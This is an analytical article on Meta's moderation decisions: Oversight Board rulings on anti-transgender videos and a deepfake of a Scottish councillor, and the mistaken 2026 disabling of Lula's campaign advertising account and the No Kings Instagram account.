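This rule protects both a voter arguing about military recruitment and someone who writes "gay people are mentally ill" under a stranger's wedding photograph, where nobody is discussing a policy or a doctrine. Reviewers don't have to decide whether the comment contributes to a debate, because its subject alone is enough to allow it. The bullying rules may still protect the couple, but only if the comment attacks them as individuals.

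There is a decent argument for deciding by subject, since a blanket allowance is at least predictable. Some people sincerely hold the views they post, often for religious reasons, and a reviewer with a few seconds can't tell conviction from malice. Reviewers would probably also disagree as much about what is political as about what is funny.

But Meta has not applied its argument about political discourse evenly. Religion is a political subject too, and people often insult one another over it, yet Meta still forbids users to call Muslims or Catholics mentally ill. Meta has not explained why gender and sexual orientation should be exceptions.

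#### Fewer removals

Hate speech removals on Facebook and Instagram have fallen steeply. An Australian royal commission on antisemitism heard in July 2026 that Facebook removed about 5.8 million pieces in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. Instagram's removals fell from 7.4 million to 2 million, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission*.

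GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* links the fall to the new rules on gender and sexuality, but those rules can explain only part of it. The figures cover hateful conduct of every kind, and in the same month Meta stopped using software to search for less severe violations and began to rely more on users' reports. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, would not tell the commission how much of the drop was due to that switch. Without separate figures for posts about transgender people, nobody outside Meta can say how much of the drop came from posts that the new rules permit and how much from violations that nobody reported.

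Meta has also continued to remove posts by mistake. The Advocate reported that in 2026 the Oversight Board found Meta had wrongly removed a pro-lesbian Instagram post under the same hateful conduct policy.

### Two videos before the Oversight Board

In August 2024, months before the rewrite, the Oversight Board accepted appeals over two videos that Meta had left up. According to Tech Policy Press' *Meta’s Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass*, both came from Libs of TikTok, an influential account known for its hostility to transgender people.

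In the first post, on Facebook, a woman films herself confronting a transgender woman in a women's bathroom at an American university. She says she pays a lot of money to be safe there. The other woman answers that safety in the bathroom matters to her too. In the caption, the poster calls the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and asks why this is tolerated. The video had about 43,000 views, and nine users reported it.

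The second post, on Instagram, shows a transgender girl winning a state championship race while some spectators disapprove. The caption names her, although she was under 18, and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". The post had about 140,000 views and one report.

On 23 April 2025 the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave both videos up, with a minority dissenting. Meta applies new rules to old posts, so the Board considered the policies from before and after January.

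#### The test for hateful conduct

Nobody disputed that gender identity was a protected characteristic, so the Board had to decide whether either caption contained an attack listed in Meta's policy. All its members agreed that neither did under the new rules, but they disagreed about two rules in the older version.

Under the old ban on denying a group's existence, Meta distinguished between denying that one person belongs to a group and denying that the group exists. The majority accepted this distinction, under which a user would have had to write something like "nobody is transgender" to break the rule. The minority thought the captions amounted to such a statement, because calling someone a boy who "thinks" he's a girl treats every transgender identity as a delusion.

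The majority's reading is closer to the wording of the rule. The minority is right about what the caption implies, but a rule that covered every such implication would have covered almost any statement that sex should count for more than gender identity.

The majority was less convincing on calls for exclusion. It found none in the bathroom video because nobody told the woman to leave, but a person who asks why something is tolerated usually thinks it shouldn't be. The majority had a stronger argument available, because Meta's guidance already permitted calls to exclude transgender athletes from sports and let specialists permit the same for bathrooms. Even if the captions were calls for exclusion, the race video would have stayed up, and the bathroom video could have stayed up if it had been escalated to those specialists.

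#### The test for bullying

One part of Meta's bullying policy forbids "claims about gender identity" aimed at an individual, and Meta told the Board that this includes misgendering. Both captions contained such a claim, so the outcome under this rule depended on whether the two people qualified for protection.

| Person targeted | Does the rule against misgendering protect them? |
|---|---|
| Private adult | Only if they report the post themselves |
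| Adult public figure | No |
| Private person aged 13 to 17 | Yes, whoever reports it |
| Involuntary public figure aged 13 to 17 | Yes, whoever reports it |
| Voluntary public figure aged 13 to 17 | No |

The woman in the bathroom video was a private adult. Meta said it would have found a violation if she had reported the video herself, but she had not, and nine reports from other people could not substitute for hers. The whole Board agreed that the rule worked this way. Meta argues that friends insult each other in fun and an outsider can't tell whether the target minds. That reasoning makes sense for banter in a comment thread, but much less for a video in which a stranger confronts somebody in a bathroom. A person who has been filmed also may not know that the video is online.

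The athlete's protection depended on whether she was a voluntary public figure. Meta treats people as public figures once they appear in a certain number of news articles, and it considers a minor an involuntary public figure if they have not "engaged with their fame". Meta decided that the girl had engaged with hers because she had spoken to a school newspaper about her transition in 2023. The Board found this insufficient.

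The majority also reached the same result by reasoning that she had chosen to compete at state level, in front of crowds and reporters, after the press had covered her earlier races. Older teenagers can make such choices, and the majority thought she could have expected critical comments about her sex.

The minority replied that she had chosen to run, not to be famous. The press was interested in her because she was transgender, which she could not control. Under the majority's approach, she could avoid such posts only by giving up her sport. The minority called this "circular cruelty", because other people's attention to a child becomes the reason to protect the child less.

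The minority's argument is stronger. Meta's definition depends on what a young person did with their fame, but the majority relied on the race that brought the fame. Under that reading, nearly any transgender girl who does well in a state championship would lose her protection as soon as reporters noticed her.

Meta added that it would have kept both videos up even if they had broken its rules, because they were newsworthy. In Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), the company had already said the same about calls for exclusion, citing the political debate over bathrooms. If the woman herself had reported the video, an ordinary reviewer might therefore have removed it and a specialist might have put it back, even though Meta would have agreed that it bullied her.

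### Contested questions and personal harm

The majority set a high threshold for removing posts that contribute to public debate. It argued that international human rights standards require anyone restricting speech to show a direct and immediate connection between that speech and a specific threat. It applied the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN framework for identifying incitement to hatred using six factors, including the speaker's influence and the likelihood of harm. It accepted that the account was provocative and influential, but found no explicit or implied call for violence or discrimination, and no likelihood that either would soon follow.

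The strongest argument for this position is that the disputed words state the very point people disagree about. Legislatures and sports bodies are still deciding whether sex or gender identity should determine who enters a race. People who think it should be sex need to be able to say that a particular competitor is male, because that is the reason for their objection. A platform that forbids the statement lets only the other side state its premise. People can't always speak in general terms, since arguments about fairness begin with actual races and winners. In a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2024), a paediatrician asked the Board to balance transgender people's rights against those of women and girls to protected spaces. A rule that classed such views as hatred would remove them from a debate that will affect the law.

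The other position is based on harm to the people in the videos. A girl whom an account names and mocks in front of 140,000 viewers suffers the same humiliation whether or not a legislature is debating sports. She can't reply to an audience of that size, and unlike the adults arguing about eligibility, she has to go to school with people who have seen the video. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, has long argued that targeted misgendering damages transgender people's mental health, as The 19th (2025) reported. Free expression also supports this position, because people who expect abuse stop posting or competing. Banning captions that ridicule a named teenager would take little from the debate, since users could still discuss the race and call the result unfair.

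The minority went further and found that both videos incited discrimination. It cited FBI figures showing that anti-LGBTQ bias motivated more than 20 percent of US hate crimes in 2023. It also cited at least 447 incidents against transgender and non-binary people that GLAAD documented in 2024, hundreds of hateful comments under the posts, and threats that others had made against people the account featured. It argued that platforms should act before violence is imminent.

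This evidence is good support for the claim that transgender people face serious danger, but weaker support for the claim that these two captions added to it. The minority called the link between such rhetoric and violence "undeniable", but the decision contains no information about what happened to either person after the videos appeared. The majority was probably right about incitement.

Incitement is the wrong test for the race video, though, because a bullying rule exists to prevent distress, isolation and self-harm, all of which a post can cause without making violence more likely. The majority acknowledged that the bullying policy has a different purpose, then relied on the athlete's supposed choice to be a public figure. Meta could have removed this caption as bullying of a minor and left up every general argument about girls' sports, without treating opposition to transgender athletes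 as hatred.

Some members of the majority thought Meta was free to ban misgendering more widely if it wrote a clear rule and enforced it consistently, but that human rights standards did not require it to. On their view, both Twitter's 2018 rule and the deletion of that rule could have been legitimate. The majority also suggested milder measures than removal, such as keeping posts out of recommendations or limiting how people share them. Meta had such an option for the race video and did not use it.

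### Meta's answers to the Board

The Board also made four recommendations. It was worried that Meta had announced the January changes hastily, without publishing any study of their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to identify how the changes might harm LGBTQ people, take steps to prevent that harm, and report publicly every six months.

In June 2025 Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand and had considered safeguards such as other policies and user reports. It did not publish the assessment. In its March 2026 report, Meta said it was still "assessing feasibility" and promised more detail in its next report.

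The second recommendation, the easiest to carry out, was that Meta replace the word "transgenderism" in its policy with "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation." The Board objected to the word because it presents being transgender as an ideology. Meta answered that a clear explanation of its rules may sometimes need language that offends people. A list of banned slurs does need such language, but the Board's phrase is as clear as Meta's and would not change how any post is treated. The Advocate reported that the word was still in the policy in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*, GLAAD objects to calling an identity a "concept" or "ideology" because it reduces the identity to an opinion that others can debate. The label also matters in practice because Meta generally lets users attack concepts but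 not people.

The other two recommendations concerned people who have to report bullying themselves. The Board wanted Meta to let users name trusted accounts that could report for them. Meta said this would be technically difficult and open to abuse, and by March 2026 it had not decided whether to do it. The risk of abuse seems manageable, because the target would choose the accounts in advance.

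A target's own report can also get lost. When many people report one post, Meta's system groups the reports and may send a reviewer only one of them. If that report came from a stranger, the reviewer sees no complaint from the target and leaves the post up. The Board asked Meta to pick the report most likely to come from the person in the post. Meta said that several people review a much-reported post before software starts closing further reports automatically, which makes it more likely that one of them sees the target's report. By March 2026 Meta had agreed to partly carry out the recommendation, but was still working out with its engineers what it could do.

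## A faked video of a Scottish councillor, judged under three policies

In November 2025 a Labour Party councillor in Scotland reported a Facebook video of herself, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. In the video, her likeness says that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too," which she never said. Ten months later the Oversight Board assessed the video under three of Meta's policies and reached a different result under each.

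### The video and the two reports

The video looks realistic, but the sound doesn't quite match the movements of the councillor's face. The Oversight Board's decision *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (17 September 2026) treats this mismatch as a sign of fabrication.

The user had posted the video in an album with another video, which showed a man waving a Palestinian flag at a protest, with apparently synthetic audio of him praising Antifa, a left-wing anti-fascist movement. The album also contained a seemingly genuine photograph of several women, including the councillor, holding signs against the far right, and it named the women. The caption accused the councillor of tax evasion without offering evidence.

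At the time, protesters across the United Kingdom were objecting to housing asylum seekers in hotels, and some said it put women in danger. The councillor had joined counter-protesters who called that claim racist disinformation, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026). The fake showed her conceding the claim she had publicly rejected and excusing the crime.

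She and another user reported the post for bullying and harassment. Both appealed after Meta's systems did not send their reports to a human reviewer, but the appeals were not sent to one either. The other user then appealed to the Board. Specialists at Meta examined the post only after the Board selected the case, which it announced in May 2026, and they left the video up without a label. The album and video together drew more than 5,000 views.

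The councillor had also gone to the police. She told the Board that the invented words contradicted everything she stood for, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026). She called the copying of her voice "quite traumatic", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026).

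### Meta's reasons

Meta gave a separate reason under each policy. Its bullying rules let private adults, but not adult public figures, report "unwanted manipulated imagery" of themselves and have it removed. Under the hateful conduct policy, Meta read the sentence about rape as a claim about some refugees, not all or most of them. Meta did not treat the video as misinformation it should remove, because no trusted partner had flagged it and the video did not interfere with an election. Scotland voted on 7 May 2026, but the councillor was not up for re-election that year.

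Being a candidate can affect whether a platform removes a deepfake. Engadget noted that Meta had removed one of Catherine Connolly, an Irish presidential candidate, for breaking its standards. But Meta's election rules mostly protect the voting process, so even a candidate could not rely on them to get every falsely attributed opinion removed.

Meta then had to decide about a label. Its milder label, "AI Info", tells viewers that AI was involved. The more prominent "High Risk" labels, including a "High Risk AI" version, are for material especially likely to seriously mislead people about an important public issue. Meta thought this video did not qualify for a "High Risk" label because no election or crisis was under way, few people had engaged with it and it was satirical. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) describes the video as apparently intended "for comedic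 effect".

None of these reasons is very good. Engagement is a poor guide to whether a post needs a label, because a label is most useful before the post spreads. Bot Mutiny reports that Meta considered the video satire because it inverted the councillor's known position. Viewers have to know that position to notice the inversion. Few people outside her area are likely to know what a local councillor thinks about asylum hotels, so the video would fool more people than a similar one of a prime minister.

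The video did not get the milder label because the uploader had not disclosed the use of AI, as Karissa Bell reported for Engadget in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally'* (2026). Meta did not penalise the uploader for this omission either. In this case, it treated the uploader more leniently than a user who declares a fake and gets a label on it.

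### What a trusted partner decides

Trusted partners are independent organisations, agencies and researchers around the world that alert Meta to emerging risks. According to Meta, the councillor's video could be removed as misinformation only if a trusted partner flagged it as false and likely to contribute directly to imminent harm. The councillor could report the video as bullying, and anyone could report it as hate speech. But ordinary users could not make it eligible for removal as misinformation, and neither could the councillor, although she was best placed to say whether she had spoken the words.

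During the pandemic Meta left the truth of medical claims to health authorities, and a local organisation may similarly know things about a town that a reviewer elsewhere does not. Such an organisation could have told Meta whether the threats that counter-protesters had reported made violence against this woman likely, so the requirement makes sense for judging harm. It makes very little sense for judging whether the video was fake, since Meta already accepted that the footage appeared to be AI-generated.

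It also favours posts that somebody important has noticed. A partner would have had no particular reason to watch a small album about a local politician. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* describes a similar problem with sexualised deepfakes. Meta treats attention from trusted partners, police or the press as a sign that the person depicted did not consent, while people without such attention have to report the images themselves.

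A flag would not have been enough anyway, because Meta would still have had to find a risk of imminent harm. Meta also still uses fact-checkers in Britain, and a rating of "altered" from one of them would have sharply cut the video's reach, but none reviewed it.

### Three findings

The Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hateful conduct. It then considered what should have happened under the misinformation policy if the video had not broken that rule.

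| Policy | What the decision turned on | The Board's finding | Result under that policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | Does the video accuse refugees as a group? | Yes, by a majority: it alleges serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour | Removal |
| Misinformation | Is the deception serious enough for removal, or only for a label? | Only for a label, by a majority | Stays up with a "High Risk AI" label |
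| Bullying and harassment | Does the rule protect this target? | No, because she is a public figure | Stays up |

#### Hateful conduct: who was the target?

One minority disagreed with the majority at the first step. It thought the video targeted the councillor's supposed views rather than all or most refugees, and that political speech should in any case be harder to remove.

The wording partly supports the minority and Meta. "White people do that too" plainly doesn't mean that all white people commit rape, so the matching claim about refugees doesn't have to mean all of them either. But people rarely write "all" when they insult a group, and a rule that required the word would catch almost nobody. The video also uses "refugees" and "they" without limiting the accusation to particular people.

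The minority is probably right that the councillor was the main target, but that doesn't excuse the video, because the insult to her depends on the insult to refugees. She looks monstrous only if the viewer accepts that refugees rape women and that she doesn't mind. Meta's satire exception would be hard to apply because the video mocks the councillor for tolerating what the hateful claim describes and treats that claim as true, whereas the "two buttons" cartoon attributed a hateful sentence to its target in order to mock the sentence. The majority has the better argument, though the case is closer than an order to remove the video might suggest.

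#### Misinformation: which remedy?

Two other minorities disagreed with the majority about misinformation, in opposite directions. One agreed that the video should stay up under this policy but thought a "High Risk" label was too restrictive. It considered the video a familiar kind of political satire that needed only the "AI Info" label and should not be demoted.

The other minority would have removed the video. It cited the seriousness of the harm and how few AI labels Meta applies. If Meta almost never applies the label, a policy of labelling such videos instead of removing them leaves nearly all of them up without a label.

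This criticism is hard to answer when applied to Meta's general practice. It is less persuasive as a reason for removing this particular video, because the Board can order a label and Meta has to apply it. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* records that the Board did so in March 2026 over a fabricated video of an attack on Israel. The minority's preference for "AI Info" is open to a different objection. Viewers who don't recognise a fake need a prominent label, which would do little to spoil the joke for those who do.

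The majority called Meta's arguments about timing and reach "unconvincing", according to Bot Mutiny. This went further than some of the Oversight Board's earlier rulings. In June 2025 the Board had required a label on probably manipulated audio in Iraqi Kurdish, but that case arose during an election. The Israeli video concerned a war, and the Board stressed that it could mislead people "at a critical time". The councillor's video appeared during an ordinary, if bitter, political argument. EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, had already argued in a case about the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar that AI-generated material should be labelled even if it is satirical or appears well away from an election.

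#### Bullying: a councillor and a minister

On bullying the Board agreed with Meta that the councillor was a public figure, and its summary mentions no dissent.

The published rule may not cover her, though. Meta's list of public figures includes state and national officials, but not local councillors. She could still qualify if she had received enough news coverage, but the Board relies on her elected office in its summary.

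In a comment published by the Oversight Board, the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian organisation, objected to treating a councillor and a cabinet minister alike. A councillor may have no press office or lawyers. The group proposed separate tiers for senior and local officials, and protection for all officials against fabricated statements.

The first proposal is easier to defend. Letting every official remove invented quotations would threaten much political comedy, and ministers have other ways to respond to a fake. A separate tier for local politicians would also fit Meta's bullying policy, which already has four tiers.

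The councillor might not have fared much better as a private person. On the same day, the Board decided a second case, about a young Muslim woman in Europe who had volunteered for a women's health campaign. Somebody had altered a real interview so that she appeared to announce an official health post, give advice while eating junk food and do absurd exercises. Meta had left that video up too. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the rule on unwanted manipulated imagery does not cover "fabrication or misrepresentation of a person's actions or conduct".

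This is hard to reconcile with Meta's reason in the councillor's case, which implied that her public role kept the rule from protecting her. Under Meta's reading of the rule in the campaigner's case, a private woman who reported an identical fake of herself could also have had her report rejected. The Board ordered Meta to remove the campaigner's video as bullying and recommended extending the definition to deepfakes that show private individuals saying or doing things they never said or did.

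### A complaint about her, a ruling about refugees

The councillor had complained that Facebook was showing people a false version of her, but the Board had the video taken down because of its remarks about refugees. She got the outcome she wanted mostly because the forger had chosen an insult that also attacked a protected group.

If the forger had instead made her confess to the tax evasion alleged in the caption, the video would have been just as false and perhaps more damaging, since voters may find that easier to believe. It would not have attacked refugees, and the bullying rule would still not have protected her, so under the majority's reasoning it would probably have stayed up with a label.

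That may be the right answer. If politicians could have any false depiction of themselves deleted, some would use the power against critics, and Meta would have to rule on many disputes about what a politician really thinks. A label addresses the deception while leaving the criticism in place, which is a fair compromise for a video like this one if the label appears early. A "High Risk AI" label in November 2025 would have helped the councillor more than a removal order the following September, when most of the video's audience had presumably already seen it.

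The councillor reported the video as bullying. That was a natural description of what had happened to her, but the bullying policy was the only one of the three under which the Board found no remedy. The Ukrainian group noted that Meta has no separate option for reporting AI-manipulated video or audio of a public figure, and suggested creating one and sending those reports to a specialised queue.

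### The recommendations and Meta's reply

The Board called Meta's safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (TechCentral.ie) lists nine recommendations in the councillor's case and three in the campaigner's, but *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (Constantin, 2026) lists nine in total for the two cases.

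The central proposal would lower the threshold for "High Risk" labels, so that Meta no longer reserves them for elections and crises. According to TecnoAndroid, the Board also wants Meta to:

- demote labelled posts, keep them out of recommendations and stop them from earning money
- add obstacles such as a warning screen that viewers must click through
- increase the penalties for users who repeatedly share such posts
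- apply its rules on voter and census interference everywhere, not just in the United States
- publish yearly figures on its use of labels, including on posts about politicians, and let researchers search for labelled posts.

Bell reports another request, that Meta give priority to AI-generated content when users report it. This directly addresses what went wrong here, because a better label doesn't help someone whose report never reaches a person who could apply it.

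The proposal on money addresses a problem that Niamh McIntyre, a reporter at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, described in another public comment. McIntyre told the Board that creators abroad produce much of the AI-generated political material aimed at British Facebook users, and do so for income. One creator in Pakistan claimed to earn $1,500 a month from a single page, though McIntyre could not verify this. A deepfake of Keir Starmer praising "crazy violent Muslim immigrants" had 400,000 views before McIntyre reported it to Meta. Cutting off payments might discourage these creators, but it would not deter someone who only wanted to discredit a local opponent.

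Any labelling rule also requires Meta to recognise synthetic video. *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that British ministers cited the lack of a reliable method for doing this when they rejected the ban. The lack of a reliable method is a serious problem for convincing fakes, but it does not explain Meta's decision about this video.

Meta welcomed both rulings and said it would comply within seven days, according to The Standard's *Oversight Board blasts 'inadequate' Meta safeguards for AI deepfakes*. It had 60 days to answer the recommendations, and on its page about the campaigner's case it promised initial responses after a review. Meta's record gives little reason to expect quick changes. In May 2026 it was still "assessing feasibility" of using the "High Risk" labels more often, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and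 Bolder on AI Content*, and Bell notes that Meta has not agreed to many of the Board's earlier recommendations on labels.

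## Political accounts disabled under fraud and automation rules in 2026

In autumn 2026 Meta wrongly disabled two prominent political accounts for suspected fraud and automation, not for anything they had said. The re-election campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, lost its account after Meta's software mistook a campaign advertisement for a scam. No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, lost its account after the software reacted to bot-like traffic. Exceptions for satire or newsworthiness are little help in such cases, because a campaign accused of running a scam needs to show that its advertisement wasn't one.

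### The Lula campaign's advertising account

On 23 September, eleven days before the first round of the presidential election, Meta disabled the account that Lula's campaign used to buy its official advertisements. Luiz (2026), in *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno*, quotes Meta's notice, which said that some of the campaign's activities did not follow the rules, without naming a rule, and that the campaign could ask for a review.

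The campaign appealed to Meta the next day and demanded the account back within six hours, though the account may already have been working by then. Agência Brasil's *Meta desabilitou anúncios do perfil de Lula no Facebook* (2026) reported that service returned to normal on the day of the block, and Meta later said the account was down for little more than an hour.

Even an hour's restriction can matter to Brazilian candidates because they depend heavily on Meta's advertising. Electoral rules forbid platforms from recommending candidates' accounts algorithmically, so candidates have to pay for extra reach, and Google stopped selling political advertisements in 2024, according to Sampi's *Meta admite que contas de Lula foram prejudicadas por restrições* (2026).

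Meta took almost three weeks to explain the block. It told Brazil's electoral court on 13 October that its fraud controls had mistaken an advertisement for an imitation of a government social programme. Correio Braziliense's *Meta nega interferência política na eleição e diz que 'não toma partido'* (2026) quotes a fuller public statement. Lula's own government had asked for the tougher checks that caught his campaign. They were part of a wider sweep under an agreement that Meta had signed on 13 April with the Advocacia-Geral da União (AGU), the office that represents the federal government in court.

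The AGU had sued Meta in April 2025 over at least 1,770 fraudulent advertisements. According to O Povo's *AGU acusa Meta de enriquecer com anúncios fraudulentos em suas redes* (2025), the advertisements offered real or invented government programmes and used official logos alongside manipulated images of politicians. Most promised people money if they first paid a bogus fee. A president's genuine advertisement about a social programme probably shares several of those features.

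Meta argued in its court filing that both parties to the agreement had recognised that stronger detection could have side effects (Folha de Pernambuco's *Meta nega favorecimento à campanha de Flávio Bolsonaro em resposta ao TSE*). That is a fair defence of occasional mistakes, but if Meta expected them, it could have had a person check before the software disabled a presidential candidate's account.

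Sampi reports internal messages in which Meta employees said that an error over "suspicious activity" stopped both Lula's campaign and that of his main rival, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, from uploading advertisements during that hour. Meta's public explanation mentions only Lula's account and one misread advertisement. If the error affected both campaigns, that advertisement can't be the whole cause, and the incident is poor evidence of favouritism. Bolsonaro's campaign denies that its account had any problem.

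### The accusation of favouritism and the court's orders

On 10 October Lula's campaign accused Meta of trying to interfere in the election on behalf of Bolsonaro, a son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. The two candidates were to meet in a runoff on 25 October. The campaign had new complaints besides the September block. View counts on Instagram videos had frozen or dropped to zero on 7 October, and for almost 24 hours from 9 October the campaign could not pay to promote its existing Instagram posts. It estimated that 1.3 million people missed its advertisements as a result.

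Meta called the accusation false and said it took no side in any election. It attributed the promotion fault to a code update that affected thousands of advertisers in several countries (JC's *Meta admite falhas na campanha de Lula, mas nega interferência nas eleições* (2026)), and said the counting fault had affected creators in more than 100 countries. Meta said publicly that the counting fault lasted about five hours, but Folha de Pernambuco's report of the company's court filing gives times 18 hours apart.

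| Date | What the electoral court did | Meta's response or the result |
|---|---|---|
| By 11 October | Gave Meta 48 hours to explain the September block and preserve its moderation records | Meta admitted the mistaken block and the counting fault, but objected to giving data on other people's accounts |
| 15 October | Ordered equal treatment of both campaigns and human review of restrictions on their advertising, with a fine of R$500,000 a day | The full court confirmed the order unanimously the next day |
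| 18 October | Gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had complied, or pay R$1 million a day | Meta said on 19 October that it had |
| 10 November | Fined Meta R$7.5 million for nine days of non-compliance | The court found insufficient proof of deliberate favouritism |

Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze issued the order on 15 October. It gave Meta two hours to reassess any automated restriction on a campaign's advertising and justify the decision to the court, according to Correio Braziliense's *TSE proíbe Meta de limitar alcance de Lula e Flávio* (2026). Meta said it had corrected the September mistake faster than that. The order would have made more difference to the explanation, which the campaign would have received within hours instead of weeks.

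Lula won the runoff. In November the court fined Meta only for disobeying its orders, and Folha de Pernambuco's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens judiciais* makes clear that the ruling did not clear Meta of favouritism. The type of case the campaign had brought did not allow expert evidence, and Meta had supplied some of its data in aggregate form or in a foreign language. Bellizze said the court could not verify Meta's explanations for the faults because only Meta had the relevant data.

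### The No Kings account

On Saturday 17 October No Kings held nearly 3,000 events across the United States to encourage early voting in the midterm elections of 3 November. Its Instagram account disappeared at about 1.30 p.m. New York time, according to TheWrap's *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*. The public could see it again after roughly 90 minutes, but the organisers did not regain full access until 5.33 p.m., when much of the day was over.

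Meta explained the suspension three times in two days. It first told the organisers it had "made a bad call", according to Common Dreams' *Fears of Big Tech Censorship Grow*. Later that Saturday, Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, wrote that accounts that post, share or comment very frequently can trigger automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours.

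On Sunday Stone changed the explanation, saying the spike had been mainly in what the account was reading, not in what it posted. Meta's network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the earlier rate, in bursts that looked like bot traffic. The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* quotes Stone's statement at length. About an hour later, an automated review found the removal was a mistake and restored the page, but administrators' access took longer to fix.

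The coalition said that this still did not make sense. Its point that it had rarely posted is a good answer to the first explanation but does not address the second, since an account can read thousands of pages without posting. It would help to know whether anyone at No Kings was running such a tool. The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension* noted that Stone did not say which tool it was, who was operating it or what for.

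If the second explanation is right, the software was partly correct, because the traffic that resembled a bot's did come from an automated tool. The worse mistake was taking the page offline, which hid unrelated posts on the day when people most wanted to see them. Meta could instead have slowed the requests or asked an administrator to confirm who was logged in.

### Cross-check and the Board's statement

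Meta's cross-check programme is meant to prevent such mistakes. A person has to review a proposed action against accounts the company has designated, including those of important civic groups, before Meta carries it out.

The Oversight Board criticised Meta over both cases on 20 October, in a statement that Exame (2026) printed at length. The Board said that Meta's systems for preventing errors should have caught the No Kings mistake, and that it was unclear why the coalition's accounts were not in cross-check. It did not mention cross-check in connection with Lula. It called that case over-enforcement of the anti-fraud rules and said it should have gone to an internal team of specialists. Meta doesn't have to act on the statement because it was not a ruling on an appeal.

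The Board has a strong case on No Kings because the coalition had organised large national protests before, and Meta could have known the date of this one. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, asked how Meta could have been unprepared for the biggest day of anti-Trump protest of the campaign (Mint's *Outrage as Meta mistakenly suspends ‘No Kings Coalition’ Instagram account*) and called for an investigation.

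Cross-check might not have helped, though. Stone described the work of a network security system, and the Board did not say whether such systems check accounts against the cross-check list before acting. Waiting also carries a risk, because a sudden burst of automated activity can mean that someone has stolen the account. The programme protects only accounts Meta has already decided are important. A group organising one rally in one town would not be on the list or have senators to complain on its behalf.

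Better notices and appeals would help that group more. In June 2026, the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) upheld a permanent ban on an account that had threatened a journalist but raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts. The Board asked for clear information and fair appeals, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026). The notice Lula's campaign received three months later gave little information, and a small advertiser would have learned no more from it.

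The Board also repeated its request, made after Brazil's 2022 election, that Meta publish data on how well its election work succeeds. Meta publishes counts of archived advertisements and removed accounts, but these do not show how many of its decisions were wrong.

### Ordinary errors, or a political choice by default

There is a good case that both incidents were ordinary errors. A fake benefits offer and a burst of page requests are not political signals. Meta reversed both decisions quickly and admitted they were wrong. The leaked messages from Brazil contain no admission of interference. In those about the 9 October promotion fault, employees complained that engineers in the United States were too relaxed about it, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hurt Lula.

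It is understandable to suspect a motive, but a motive doesn't show that anyone acted on it. Agência Brasil noted that in January 2025 Zuckerberg promised to work with Trump against governments that he said were persecuting American companies, and Lula's government wants to regulate those companies.

The other reading is that enforcing rules without checking whether an account is political is a political choice by default. The best support for this reading is that a rule with the same wording for everyone can still lead to more errors for some people than others. Incumbents have more reason than challengers to advertise federal programmes, so a filter for fake government programmes will probably flag incumbents wrongly more often.

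Meta's chatbot is a clearer example from the same campaign. To comply with Brazilian election rules, Meta had blocked it from making images of candidates. The block covered the names "Lula" and "Flávio Bolsonaro" but missed "Luiz" or "Flávio" when a user added the candidate's ballot number, according to Exame's *Meta admite que IA liberou geração de propaganda sobre Flávio* (2026). The gap was formally the same for both men, but Brazilians hardly ever call the president Luiz and often call the senator Flávio, so an ordinary request for a Lula poster failed while one for his rival could succeed.

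That block also shows that Meta checked who was a candidate when it had to restrict what users could do. It needed the same information to keep candidates' official profiles out of recommendations. The fraud controls apparently did not use that information to protect a candidate's advertising account, though there is no obvious technical reason why they couldn't have.

The court ordered human review before the block, which is more sensible than exempting candidates from fraud checks. Scammers already use politicians' faces and could exploit an exemption. Meta's automated checks can also be too lenient. MundoNow's *Meta bloquea anuncios de Lula a días de las elecciones* (2026) reported that Amnesty International submitted 15 fictitious election advertisements, 14 of them containing misinformation. Meta's system accepted eight and held seven for identity checks. The researchers cancelled all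 15 before publication.

The second reading is right that Meta made a choice, but calling the choice "political" is misleading if it means taking a side. The fraud filter would have been just as likely to catch a right-wing president, and the bot detector would have been just as likely to catch a pro-Trump rally that used the same tool. Meta accepted the risk that campaigns would sometimes lose their accounts at their busiest moments, and it is fair to blame Meta for that even without proof of bias.

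Lula's lawyers told the court that repeated errors favouring one candidate formed a pattern, and that Meta should be held responsible even without proof of intent, according to TNOnline's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisões de isonomia* (2026). But the campaign had compiled its list from errors that hurt its own side, which weakens the claim of a pattern. Meta says Bolsonaro's campaign reported the same counting fault, and Bolsonaro's side also complained to the court that Meta was harming its content (Veja's *TSE manda a Meta comprovar que dá igualdade de tratamento*).

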